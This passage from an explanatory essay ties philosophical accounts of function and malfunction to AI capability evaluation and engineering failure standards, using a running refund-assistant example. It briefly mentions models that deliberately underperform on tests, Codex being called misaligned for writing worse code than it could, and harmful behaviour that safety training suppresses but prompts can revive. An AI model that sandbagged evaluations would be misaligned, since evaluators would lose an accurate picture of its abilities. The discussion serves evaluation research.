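The model depends heavily on the list of conditions. If the list could include anything, a stone would count as capable of answering refund questions, because the conditions could include someone hollowing it out and installing a computer. Conley replies to such worries that the list is an input to the model, and that one's theory of functions should constrain it. This is fair, but it means that the model itself doesn't distinguish a broken assistant from something that was never an assistant. He treats the stomach after exercise the same way, by listing the absence of hard exercise among the normal triggers.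 Rubner at least gives a reason for excusing that stomach, namely that the body is using its blood for something else.

A smaller technical gap is that the ranking can't compare some hearts. Suppose an odd heart beats without nerve signals but needs medication to become strong enough. Its triggers are blood and added strength, while those of D\* are blood and nerve signals. Neither list contains the other, so the odd heart is not lower than D\* and, by the definition, doesn't malfunction. Conley expects that more sophisticated formal tools could handle cases his simple model gets wrong, and this looks like one of them.

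### Whether history returns

Conley leaves open what makes one capacity privileged. It might be statistics, evolutionary history, a designer's intentions, people's attitudes, or what similar items do in nearby possible worlds, and he allows different choices in different contexts. If the right choice always turned out to be historical, a capacity account would need a historical account to supply its standard.

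*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) gives a reason to expect this. The paper criticises theories of how mental states represent the world, but its argument relies on a point about dispositions in general. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because the standard conditions for solubility exclude the film. Something has to determine these standard conditions, and sometimes the disposition itself does. We call aluminium superconductive because of how it behaves near −272°C, but we don't call water fragile even though it would shatter at that temperature.

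A part of the brain that keeps track of the surroundings can do so only if the eyes, nerves and muscles work and there is some light. If we judge its capacity by its actual conditions, it loses the capacity whenever the person puts on a blindfold. We could use standard conditions instead, but these seem to describe a body in which everything works as designed. Hundertmark holds that design is a historical notion, which for organisms refers to selection. The normal triggers for a heart, the arrival of blood and nerve signals, could also be read as describing a body in working order.

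There are ways to answer this objection. Rubner describes circumstances by what they contain, such as Arctic cold or food in the stomach, and his definition allows an item to have a function in circumstances it has never been in. The philosopher Bence Nanay says a heart's function is to pump because pumping *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever happened in the past. But we then have to say which imagined situations count, and according to Hundertmark, Nanay accepts that the answer depends partly on what we want to explain.

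Conley's model can therefore still use history, but only to settle which conditions are normal. The heart's function comes from its contribution to the circulation, not from its past as on a historical account. For artefacts, even the normal conditions may not depend on the past. A hospital can decide today that its ventilators must run for an hour without mains power, and judge the machines it owns by that standard even if no designer had it in mind. The drawback is that another hospital may choose a different standard, and the two could then disagree about whether a ventilator malfunctions without either being mistaken.

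### Rain clouds and other unwanted functions

Millikan also objects that Cummins's definition would give clouds the function of watering crops, because an explanation of how crops grow will mention the clouds that bring rain. If we add Conley's account of malfunction, a cloud that crosses a dry field without raining might be malfunctioning.

The same problem arises if the refund assistant's wrong answers deter customers from claiming refunds, because those answers then help to explain the shop's capacity to keep its money. Relative to *that* capacity, misleading customers seems to be one of the assistant's functions, and correct answers look like faults.

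Conley replies that he needs only half of Cummins's definition, the claim that having a capacity is necessary for having a function. He leaves open what else a function requires. The philosopher Marcel Weber would add no further requirement. In his view, there are far more functions than we usually mention, and a statement about what rain does for crops can be true without being worth making. Boorse, by contrast, counts only contributions to goals, and John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter count only contributions to survival and reproduction. Rain helps crops survive, so excluding clouds on these grounds probably also requires that the item with the function be part of the organism it helps.

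A restriction to goals is less useful for artefacts, because a shop may well have the goal of keeping its money. A restriction to what is typical might work better, if assistants of this type usually serve a shop by answering correctly. The maker's intention might also work better. That restriction is historical, but Conley does not object to historical restrictions. Once malfunctioning items can satisfy Cummins's definition, a theorist can also require a history of design or selection, and broken items will still have their functions.

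### Capacities with a history

Hundertmark and Marlene van den Bos combine the two families by identifying functions with selected dispositions. On their theory, a trait has the function of φ-ing if and only if selection favoured it because it had the disposition to φ. An individual item malfunctions with respect to that function if it lacks the disposition. Whether it still has the disposition depends on its present condition and surroundings.

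Hundertmark and van den Bos agree with Garson that an unplugged toaster is not dysfunctional, but they disagree about why. Garson's reason is that the problem is external, while theirs is that it is temporary. They suggest that a toaster that needed a 634-volt supply might well count as dysfunctional, as might a modern toaster 300 years ago. Eyes behind a permanently fixed iron blindfold might also count, though eyes behind a cloth one would not. On their view, a condition matters to whether an item has the disposition if that condition was stable while selection took place. Flies' nervous systems were stable while selection favoured the zebra's stripes, so a lasting change in the flies can make the stripes dysfunctional. They reserve the word "defect" for faults in the item itself.

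Their rule has an odd result if we extend it to training. If every training example about refunds included the shop's policy, the policy was a stable condition, and an assistant running without it seems to have lost the disposition that training favoured. If only some of the examples included it, its absence is more like an unplugged lead than a lost disposition. So only the assistant that had the policy in every example would malfunction without it, even though an engineer could supply the text in a minute.

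The theory handles degrees of malfunction more easily. Let X be the degree to which items had the disposition while selection favoured them, where 1 means they would have performed in every relevant situation and 0 means in none. An item at X or above doesn't malfunction, though it may still fail occasionally. An item at 0 malfunctions completely, and one in between malfunctions partly, like a keyboard on which two keys respond only to a very light touch. Conley's ranking counts the extra conditions an item needs, so it doesn't measure reliability in this way unless the description of the capacity includes a rate.

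Hundertmark's Blueprint View is an account of health based on similar ideas. Its standard is the organism's design state, in which every part that can be more or less functional is fully functional. An organism is completely healthy if and only if it can do everything it could do in that state, at least as well. A part is fully functional if it has the whole pattern of dispositions for which selection favoured it, including the absence of harmful ones. A pineal gland that released the sleep hormone melatonin at all hours would not be fully functional, nor would a heart that pumped reliably but used three times the usual energy.

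The past sets a standard made up of abilities. A broken leg impairs health because its owner could walk if her bones were as designed. An introvert may be worse than average at socialising without being unhealthy, because nothing in him departs from his design. Hundertmark thinks organisms are more like custom-made machines than mass-produced ones, so each has its own design state and a pandemic does not change the standard. Restoring an ability to its level in the design state is healing, and raising it further is enhancement.

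He accepts that even voluntary sterilisation reduces health on this view. He therefore adds a practical notion of health, which counts only the abilities that matter to the organism. He would also call someone with major depression healthy if it turned out that no part of them departed from its design, though he thinks this unlikely. He also treats surroundings more strictly than in the work with van den Bos. Only a part's most immediate dispositions determine whether it is fully functional, so a zebra whose stripes reflect light as they always did would remain in its design state even if flies stopped responding to them.

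### The refund assistant under two sets of conditions

Suppose the relevant capacity is answering at least 95 of 100 refund questions correctly. The assistant has this capacity when the policy text is in its prompt, since it gets 97 right, but lacks it without the text, when it gets 90. Conley's model therefore yields opposite results for the same assistant, depending on which conditions we treat as normal.

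Suppose first that the privileged capacity has two triggers, a customer's question and the policy text in the prompt. The assistant can reach 95 with just these, so it doesn't malfunction. It is like the rocket with an empty tank when the engineer says it can launch. The shop's website includes the prompt, so its only trigger is the customer's question. The website malfunctions because it won't reach 95 until someone also adds the policy text.

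Now suppose that the normal conditions include only the question. The assistant needs one more condition than the privileged capacity does, so it falls below the standard and malfunctions. On something like the Blueprint View, further training that brought its score to 99 would count as repair up to the level the maker designed for, and as enhancement beyond that level.

The choice remains even if the maker rewords the function. The maker could say that the assistant is for answering refund questions *when it has the policy*, much as a smoke alarm is for sounding when there is smoke. Conley shows that this is formally equivalent to listing the condition as a trigger, so the shop would still have to ask why the condition belongs there.

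The maker's instructions to shops could supply a reason, and so could the practice of other shops, if nearly all of them put their policies in the prompt. The customer might prefer the second set of conditions, since she can't see the prompt and expects a correct answer either way. People who test AI models face a similar choice when they decide how much elicitation to allow, meaning how much work to put into bringing out what a model can do. In the refund case, the scores of 90 and 97 are the same whichever conditions count as normal, so the shop could not choose between them by asking the assistant more questions.

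## Telling inability from unused ability in AI models

A model that gets 90 questions right with one prompt and 97 with another has at least two capacities, one for each set of conditions. People who test AI models usually ask a simpler question, whether the model can do the task, and they call that ability a capability. A low score doesn't settle the question, because the model may lack the ability or may have an ability that the test didn't bring out. A model that lacks the ability may need retraining, whereas a better prompt may be enough for one that has it.

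### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do the things it would reliably succeed at if it "tried", and only those. They take the idea from a long philosophical debate about human abilities, and much of their paper is about what trying could mean for something that may have no intentions.

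Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may make mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability competence and its exercise on a particular occasion performance. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture alone, so they treat the prompt, the method of picking each word and any filter on the output as background conditions, like the light in Kevin's room. Adding the policy text to the refund assistant's prompt therefore changes its performance but not its competence.

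A single success or failure is poor evidence of whether a model has an ability. A program that picked words at random would occasionally produce a right answer, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail a test item because the wording was ambiguous, its output was unstable, or the marking software misread the answer. The paper therefore looks for stable patterns across groups of similar items. If all ten of the refund assistant's errors concerned goods bought in a sale, they would be better evidence of an inability than ten errors with nothing in common.

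On a simple definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in the field assume something like this, and they argue that it counts coincidental successes as abilities. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Real tests have the same problem. Researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its high score was weak evidence of causal reasoning.

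Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across suitable questions:

*if being directed at X is the best explanation of the model's output, the model succeeds at X.*

The first half of this conditional is what they mean by trying. An evaluator can test for it by changing the input. The output should change if the edit matters to X and stay the same if it doesn't. A model that is adding should give a new answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. The model that always answers 57 gives the same answer when the number changes, so its right answer is no evidence that it can add.

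The same test would work on the refund assistant. An evaluator could change the return period in the policy text from 14 days to 21 and ask again about the coat. If the answer changes to match, the assistant is applying the policy. If it still says 30 days, something else better explains the answer, perhaps that 30-day return periods are common on the internet. An assistant that reads the policy but miscounts the days is trying and failing, and only this kind of failure counts against its ability.

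Evaluators who may discard failures as "not really attempts" can make almost any model look perfect. To guard against this, Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to decide in advance how they will test whether a model is trying, and they warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also accept that the test doesn't work for every task. In translation, for example, nearly any change to the input changes the correct output, so evaluators can't test the model with irrelevant changes. They may have to examine what happens inside the model instead.

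Models that never try pose a harder problem. Suppose training made a model so averse to hate speech that no prompt could get it to produce any. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a condition from the literature on human ability, that some action leading to the result must be practically available. For a language model, they understand availability as the probability of producing a suitable output. This handles the case, but it partly blurs the distinction between competence and performance, because whether a model can do something now depends on how likely it is to do it.

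### Misaligned or incompetent

Evaluators can use a capacity standard to sort failures as well as count them. Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an early and influential version in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, their paper on Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on computer code. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it can do what people want but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it can't.

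Their more exact version avoids the word "chooses". A model is misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can give A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They count a model as capable of a task if better prompts, or further training on far less data than the original training used, can get it to do the task, or if it can do another task that requires this one.

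They tested the idea with 158 programming problems, each with a description, a reference solution and automatic tests. For 30 of the problems they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. They gave Codex a new problem preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none. In some prompts they told it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

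Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. With no examples, Codex also did significantly worse than after correct ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models could write better code than they did, and so were misaligned.

Codex was arguably working well by the standard of its training when it produced the buggy code that the capacity standard counts as a failure. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that buggy code in the training text is more likely to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that continues bugs with bugs predicts the text better. Chen and colleagues say that Codex is better described as trying to continue its prompt than as trying to help the user. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, its buggy continuations may not have been attempts to write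 correct code, in which case they would not count against its ability to do so. *Inverse Scaling* adds that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, although the gap between their results with and without such examples grew.

The conclusion that Codex was misaligned depends on two assumptions. First, Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a little further training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. Without this assumption, they could not say that Codex was able to tell which kind of code the user wanted. Second, they had to assume that the buggy examples did not confuse Codex. If the examples did confuse it, Codex was not capable of writing good code *after reading bad code*, and the failure was one of competence. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely because the public code Codex had learned from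 is full of similar bugs.

Later results give some reason to take the second worry seriously. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug in the program the model had to complete. Four small models solved 41.1–54.9% of one set of problems on the first attempt when the beginning of the program was sound, but only 0.5–3.1% when it contained a potential bug. When they wrote the whole program themselves, they solved 3.9–9.3%, which was still better than with the buggy beginning. Sometimes they gave the same completion as they did without the bug. In other cases they seem to have reacted to the bug but failed to work around it, probably because good code contains few examples of how to do so.

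A model that notices a bug but can't work around it lacks an ability, even if it writes good code from scratch. So the fall in the score reflects both unused ability and inability. This test is also harder than the one Chen and colleagues ran, because the models had to build on the faulty code, whereas the models in Chen's test could ignore the earlier examples. The models in both experiments are years old, so the percentages are not a guide to current ones.

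Some models may also deliberately underperform on a test, and their low scores would then reflect unused ability as well.

### Drawing an ability out

The simplest kind of elicitation is a better prompt, but prompts help in different ways. Harding and Sharadin think that putting a few solved examples in the prompt mostly gets the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. They also think that training on human ratings generally makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but leaves most of the underlying abilities in place, which would explain why a clever prompt or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back.

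Evaluators can also give a model tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. If a model multiplies large numbers with a calculator, the score measures the model and the calculator together, which is the right thing to measure if the model will always have a calculator. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that if every evaluation keeps some part of the complex software around a model fixed, it makes sense to count that part as belonging to the model.

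Another method is to allow more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it solves it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, this comes to 2% for one attempt but 87% for a hundred. Whether the higher figure is relevant depends on who uses the model. A programmer with automatic tests can generate a hundred programs and keep one that passes. The shop's customer sees only one answer about her coat and can't know that another attempt might have given a better one.

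Evaluators also need to decide which failures to fix before counting the rest. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to use the best-performing version of the model and then examine what still goes wrong. It calls a bottleneck "spurious" if it is easy to fix and not a real limit on the model's capability, and "real" if it has no obvious fix. If the refund assistant lost marks because it wrote "two weeks" and the marking software accepted only "14 days", the bottleneck would be spurious on any view. If the assistant kept miscounting days however it was prompted, the bottleneck would look real.

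The word "obvious" makes this partly a judgement about the evaluator. A failure with no obvious fix today may have one next month, when someone finds a better prompt. METR's *autonomy evals guide* notes that evaluators will underestimate a model if they treat an easily fixed failure as real, and overestimate it if they dismiss a real failure as spurious. The guide aims for as much elicitation as a small, experienced team could do in about a month. This is a practical compromise between safety and cost, and a model may be capable of more than it reveals.

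Evaluators also risk fixing exactly the questions on which the model will be judged. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, describes a way to avoid this in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Evaluators remove the spurious failures on one set of tasks, then run the model on a separate set. In the refund case, an engineer could improve the prompt using one hundred questions and report the score on another hundred. The 97 would be weaker evidence if she had rewritten the prompt after reading the ten wrong answers.

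A capability score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adopt Harding and Sharadin's division between the model and its background conditions, and include tools, settings and limits on computing among the things an evaluation should specify. If evaluations specify these, two laboratories that report different scores for the same model may find that they gave it different amounts of help.

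### Errors that come from an earlier step

A model can fail a test of one ability because it lacks another ability that the task needs. For example, a model asked to add up the dice in a photograph may misread a die and then add correctly. It would be wrong to conclude that the model can't add, but it would also be misleading to call this unused ability, since the model can't do the whole task.

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, separate these cases by experiment. They studied models that accept images and video as well as text. They divided each task into smaller steps, recorded which steps depend on which, and then measured how well a model did on a step under three conditions:

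- *Natural capability* is its success rate when it gets no help with the earlier steps.
- *Intrinsic capability* is its success rate when the prompt contains the correct answers to the earlier steps.
- *Resilience capability* is its success rate when the prompt contains wrong answers to them.

If intrinsic capability is much higher than natural capability, most of the errors come from earlier steps. If the gap is small and intrinsic capability is low, the model is probably weak at the step itself. If resilience capability is lower than natural capability, wrong information hurts the model's performance more than having no information does.

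Hu and colleagues tested 12 models on ten tasks, which they divided into 46 steps with over 33,000 questions. These are the average results for steps that depend on earlier ones:

| Kind of step | Natural capability | Intrinsic capability | Share of errors removed by correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
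| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

The models did worst on the cognitive steps without help, but when given correct earlier answers, they did better on these than on the spatial and temporal steps. Their low unaided scores were therefore not good evidence of poor reasoning. The four strongest models had almost the same intrinsic capability on cognitive steps, between 0.80 and 0.83, so most of the difference in their ordinary scores came from earlier mistakes.

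A single earlier answer often made most of the difference. In one example, supplying the answer to one step raised a model's success on the final step from 0.27 to 0.65. Hu and colleagues express such a gain as a share of the original failures:

(0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.52

About half of the failures disappeared. Across the tasks, supplying only the most useful answer gave 84% of the benefit of supplying all of them. That answer was rarely the one for the step the model did worst on its own, so an engineer who repaired the weakest step would often pick the wrong one.

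Wrong earlier answers lowered the scores of all 12 models on perception and spatial steps, as one would expect, but raised those of 10 models on cognitive steps. Perhaps even a wrong answer helps a model break the problem down. The comparison with correct answers isn't quite fair, though, because Hu and colleagues gave wrong answers only as text, while they also marked correct answers on the image if those answers concerned a position in it.

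"Intrinsic" is a strong word for what the experiment measures, because the result depends on how someone has divided the task. A correct earlier answer may leave the model little to do. For example, a model that has been given the number on every die only needs to add them. The measure provides evidence about whether the model can do the remaining step, but little evidence about whether it can do the whole task.

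If we treat looking up the policy as the earlier step, the refund assistant has a natural capability of 0.90 and an intrinsic capability of 0.97. Seven of its ten errors would then come from not having the policy, and the other three from misapplying it or from questions nobody could answer. An engineer can use this breakdown even before anyone has decided whether the assistant was supposed to know the policy already.

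### When help creates an ability

Conley's model of malfunction describes elicitation well, although he developed it for things like hearts and rockets and does not make this comparison himself. A better prompt, a tool and a round of training are all extra conditions of the kind that lower an item's rank in his model.

Conley asks how far an item falls below a standard, so the assistant's need for the policy text can count against it. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities asks how much the model could do with help, so its success with the text counts as evidence of what it can do. The two approaches also differ on repair. A heart that needs surgery is still the same heart afterwards, and for Conley its capacity after surgery can be relevant to its function now. Harding and Sharadin, however, hold that further training produces a different model, because the parameters have changed.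 They still accept that needing only a little training to do a task is indirect evidence that the original model could already do it, and they suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the amount of computing required.

Like Conley's list of conditions, elicitation needs a limit on the help it allows, or an untrained network would be capable of everything that training could teach it. Chen and colleagues require training that uses much less data than the original training and that brings out latent capabilities "rather than adding new" ones. The second requirement assumes the distinction we are trying to draw, so the test has to rely mainly on the amount of training. This gives a sensible result for Codex, because turning a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 into Codex took about as much computing as training the original had, which is far too much to count as bringing out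 abilities the model already had.

What the training or other help contained is a better guide than its amount, because even a small amount may supply exactly what the model lacked. For example, one sentence can tell the refund assistant that coats must be returned within 14 days, which it could not have known before, however good it was at applying policies. If the help contained the answer, or a fact needed to find it, the model's success shows only that it can use what it was given. If the help only clarified the task, and the model then succeeds on questions the help did not cover, it probably had the ability already.

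Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers can create new abilities in a model. Some argue that it can only bring out existing ones, because a model gets no reward for a correct solution that it never produces. Several studies have also found that trained models solve fewer problems than the originals when both get many attempts. Other researchers have found the opposite and conclude that training can create new abilities.

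Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, side with the view that training creates abilities, and offer a simple explanation of how. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the probability of completing all five steps becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the model's chance of solving it is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate consistent with no successes in 128 attempts. They treat it as reliably within reach at 12.5%, where eight attempts yield one success on average. By these thresholds, the model has become able to solve a problem that it couldn't solve before, though training only improved steps that it could already sometimes do.

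To test this, they invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with one operation and tested them on problems with two to five. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the single steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Training raised the models' average performance but made them worse at some problems, including some single steps.

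The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't quite settle whether the ability is new. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a one in four chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and would almost certainly solve it in 2,000. Whether it "could" solve the problem before training depends on how many attempts we allow. For someone who can check thousands of attempts automatically, training reduced the number of attempts needed to use an existing ability, while for someone who needs a right answer the first time, it produced a new one.

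The refund assistant's rise to 99 came from training on other refund questions, and its interpretation depends on whether those questions were about this shop. If they were, the assistant may have learned the 14-day rule from them, in which case the training supplied something it lacked. If they came from shops with different policies, the assistant cannot have learned the rule that way, and more likely got better at applying whatever policy it had. An engineer could test this by changing the return period to one that appeared in none of the training examples and asking about the coat again.

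## How engineering standards and regulations define failure

A score of 90 or 97 measures what the refund assistant can do, but an engineer needs a requirement before she can record any of its answers as a failure. Engineering standards usually combine ability and requirement in one definition. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". An ability is a capacity, so an engineer can test an item for it. She can't discover the requirement by testing the item, because the requirement comes from what people intend or expect.

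According to Electropedia's entry for *required function* (2015), a requirement may be implicit in what a purchaser would be entitled to expect, and it includes what the item must not do. An assistant that calculates a refund correctly but discloses another customer's address therefore does not fulfil its required function, even if the contract does not cover addresses. Floridi and colleagues would instead call this a misfunction.

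### Losing an ability and never having had it

Unlike a kettle that boiled yesterday but will not boil today, the refund assistant may not have lost an ability, because it may have been wrong about coats since the shop installed it. The IEC has a separate term for such cases. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines a fault as an inability to perform as required due to an internal state. A fault may result from a failure or from a deficiency in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance, so the assistant can be faulty without ever having failed. Because the cause must be internal, a kettle that does not boil only because it is unplugged is not faulty. Garson similarly looks for dysfunction in a thing's own constitution.

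Electropedia's *failure* (2020), a similar definition in the vocabulary's part on lighting, excludes items consisting only of software in a note, presumably because code does not wear out. A trained model's parameters don't wear out either, but the damaged copy of the refund assistant did lose an ability when its right answers fell from 90 to 60.

Other definitions also cover things that never worked. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, an item fails when its ability ends or when it operates "in any way other than as required", as quoted by the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards group. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, quotes a 2009 definition from three standards bodies that describes a failure as an event in which a system does not perform a required function within specified limits. By contrast, *Terminology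 in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption of an ability and uses "malfunction" for an intermittent irregularity.

These definitions give different verdicts on an assistant that has always been wrong about coats and on one that usually gets coats right but occasionally slips:

| Definition | Always wrong about coats | Occasionally wrong about coats |
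|---|---|---|
| Loss of ability (Electropedia) | No failure, but a fault | Probably no failure, since the ability remains |
| End of ability, or operation other than as required (OPC Foundation) | Failure | Failure |
| Function not performed within specified limits (SEBoK) | Failure | Failure only if the limits exclude occasional slips |
| Permanent interruption of ability (IFAC) | No failure, since there was no ability to interrupt | No failure, but a malfunction |

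A definition of failure based on lost ability suits brake pads and light bulbs, which work for a while and then stop working. Most of a language model's errors don't involve losing an ability it once had, so a definition based on events suits language models better.

### When the specification is wrong

In the IEC's vocabulary, a failure results in a fault, whereas computer scientists usually treat the fault as the cause of the failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's function as what people intend it to do. A failure occurs when the service users receive deviates from that function. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

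In the refund assistant, the fault might be a strong association between clothes shops and 30-day returns, which training left in the parameters. The fault is dormant while customers ask about delivery. When a customer asks about a coat, it becomes active and produces an error, a draft answer that gives her 30 days to return it. If the shop's software checks each draft against the policy and corrects this one, the model has failed but the website has not, because the error never reached the customer.

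In this scheme, the standard for failure comes from what the system was intended to do, while the chain of causes depends on how the parts work now. Avižienis and colleagues also draw on history when they classify faults. They use eight features, including whether a fault arose in development or in use and whether a person caused it, and find 31 likely combinations. Knowing a fault's origin helps an engineer prevent the next one, but the origin does not determine what the system was supposed to do.

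A service can also comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to users. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure and attribute it to a fault in the specification, which may omit something or contain an unwarranted assumption. Suppose the specification tells the assistant to quote the standard return period, and nobody thought about defective goods. A customer whose new coat has a broken zip asks to return it on the twentieth day, after the period has ended, and the assistant tells her she is too late. The assistant has followed the specification, but the shop never meant to turn such customers away.

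The standard is then the intention behind the document. This stops a vendor from escaping criticism by writing a convenient specification, which was one of Raji and colleagues' worries. But it also means that no document can settle a dispute about whether something failed. Avižienis and colleagues accept this, and write that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

A specification can also demand too much. The United States planned a new air traffic control system that could be completely out of service for no more than 3 seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes. A system down for one minute a year would have broken the old limit and met the new one without any change in what it could do.

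Such limits are also a way to deal with occasional wrong answers. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a service failure, such as one wrong answer, from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than acceptable.

### Two standards for road vehicles

Carmakers use separate standards for systems that malfunction and systems that work as designed but are inadequate. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines the terms used in the ISO 26262 series, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour in a vehicle's safety-related electronics. Behaviour counts as malfunctioning if it departs from the design intent. The series does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does when it works as designed (ISO, 2018). Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the specification or the system's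 performance is insufficient.

Suppose a car's vision model takes an overturned lorry for a road sign. The applicable standard depends on why it made the mistake:

| Cause of the mistake | Standard |
|---|---|
| A hardware fault altered some of the model's parameters | ISO 26262 |
| A programmer's slip swapped the red and blue parts of each picture before the model received it | ISO 26262 |
| The model's training pictures included no overturned lorries | ISO 21448, for insufficient performance |
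| The specification mentioned only upright vehicles | ISO 21448, for an insufficient specification |

The two standards distinguish between departures from a design and weaknesses in the design. This differs from the distinction between defective tokens and defective types, because only the hardware fault is limited to one car. The other three causes affect every car with the same software.

This distinction is harder to apply to a trained model than to a brake, because nobody designed the model's response to any particular picture. If the design intent was to detect vehicles, missing the lorry departs from it in all four cases, and ISO 26262 seems to apply to all of them. If the intent was to run this trained model correctly on the camera's pictures, only the hardware fault and the programmer's slip depart from it. The same problem arose with Garson's goslings, where both a broad and a narrow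 description of their function fitted the facts. The narrow description seems more useful for the model because it separates cases that need different remedies. An engineer can fix a swapped colour by finding the faulty line of code, but she can find the gap in the training pictures only by thinking of situations the designers overlooked.

Engineers often detect faults by comparing duplicate parts. In an example from the ISO vocabulary, a system has two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5°C or more. The comparison fails if both sensors go wrong in the same way, which engineers call a common mode failure. Two copies of one vision model are an extreme case, because they make the same errors when given the same image. If two independent detectors each missed one vehicle in 100, both would miss about one vehicle in 10,000. Two copies with that miss rate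 would both miss one in 100, and comparing their outputs would not detect the error.

### How the definition changes the reliability figure

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as an ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. Electropedia's entry on reliability as a measure (2015) turns this into a probability, R(t), that the item performs as required from the start until time t. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour,

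R(t) = e^(−λt)

A hypothetical museum's question-answering system gives ten wrong answers in 1,000 hours. Its specification covers only tickets and opening times, and four of the wrong answers are about nearby parking, which is outside the specification. If all ten count as failures, the failure rate λ is 0.01 per hour, and the probability of 100 hours without a failure is e^(−1), or 0.37. If only the six answers within the specification count, λ is 0.006 per hour and the probability is e^(−0.6), or 0.55.

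Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for R(100 hours) runs from about 0.16 to 0.62, so chance affects the estimate more here than the definition of failure does. But more data would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. After 100,000 hours with errors at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 0.35 to 0.39, but leaving out the parking questions would still give an estimate of 0.55.

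The choice of which failures to count should also affect what they are divided by. The interval in the IEC's definition can be a time, a distance or a number of operating cycles. For a system that sits idle at night, the number of questions is probably a better measure than hours. Suppose the museum's system answered 5,000 questions, of which 1,000 were outside the specification. It was wrong on 0.15% of the questions within the specification and 0.4% of those outside it. Leaving out the four parking errors but keeping all 5,000 questions would give 0.12%, which is lower than the error rate for either kind of question.

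The IEC's note about what an item must not do gives a reason to count the parking errors. The museum never promised directions to a car park, so the system could properly have said it didn't know. Instead it invented an answer, which a visitor would be entitled to expect it not to do. So a wrong answer can be a failure even when giving no answer would not be. Someone checking whether the maker kept its promise about tickets and opening times should still use the six.

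Records from real vehicles show how much the unit matters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed tests of self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted disengagements, the times a car left autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
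| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (not clearly different from zero) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI fell over time, so a formula that assumes a constant rate would not suit them.

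A disengagement is a doubtful kind of failure, though, because it is not a crash and the human driver may have taken over from a car that would have coped. Pan and colleagues point out that counting disengagements also misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. A company could lower its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, without improving how its cars drive.

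### Counting bad reasoning as failure

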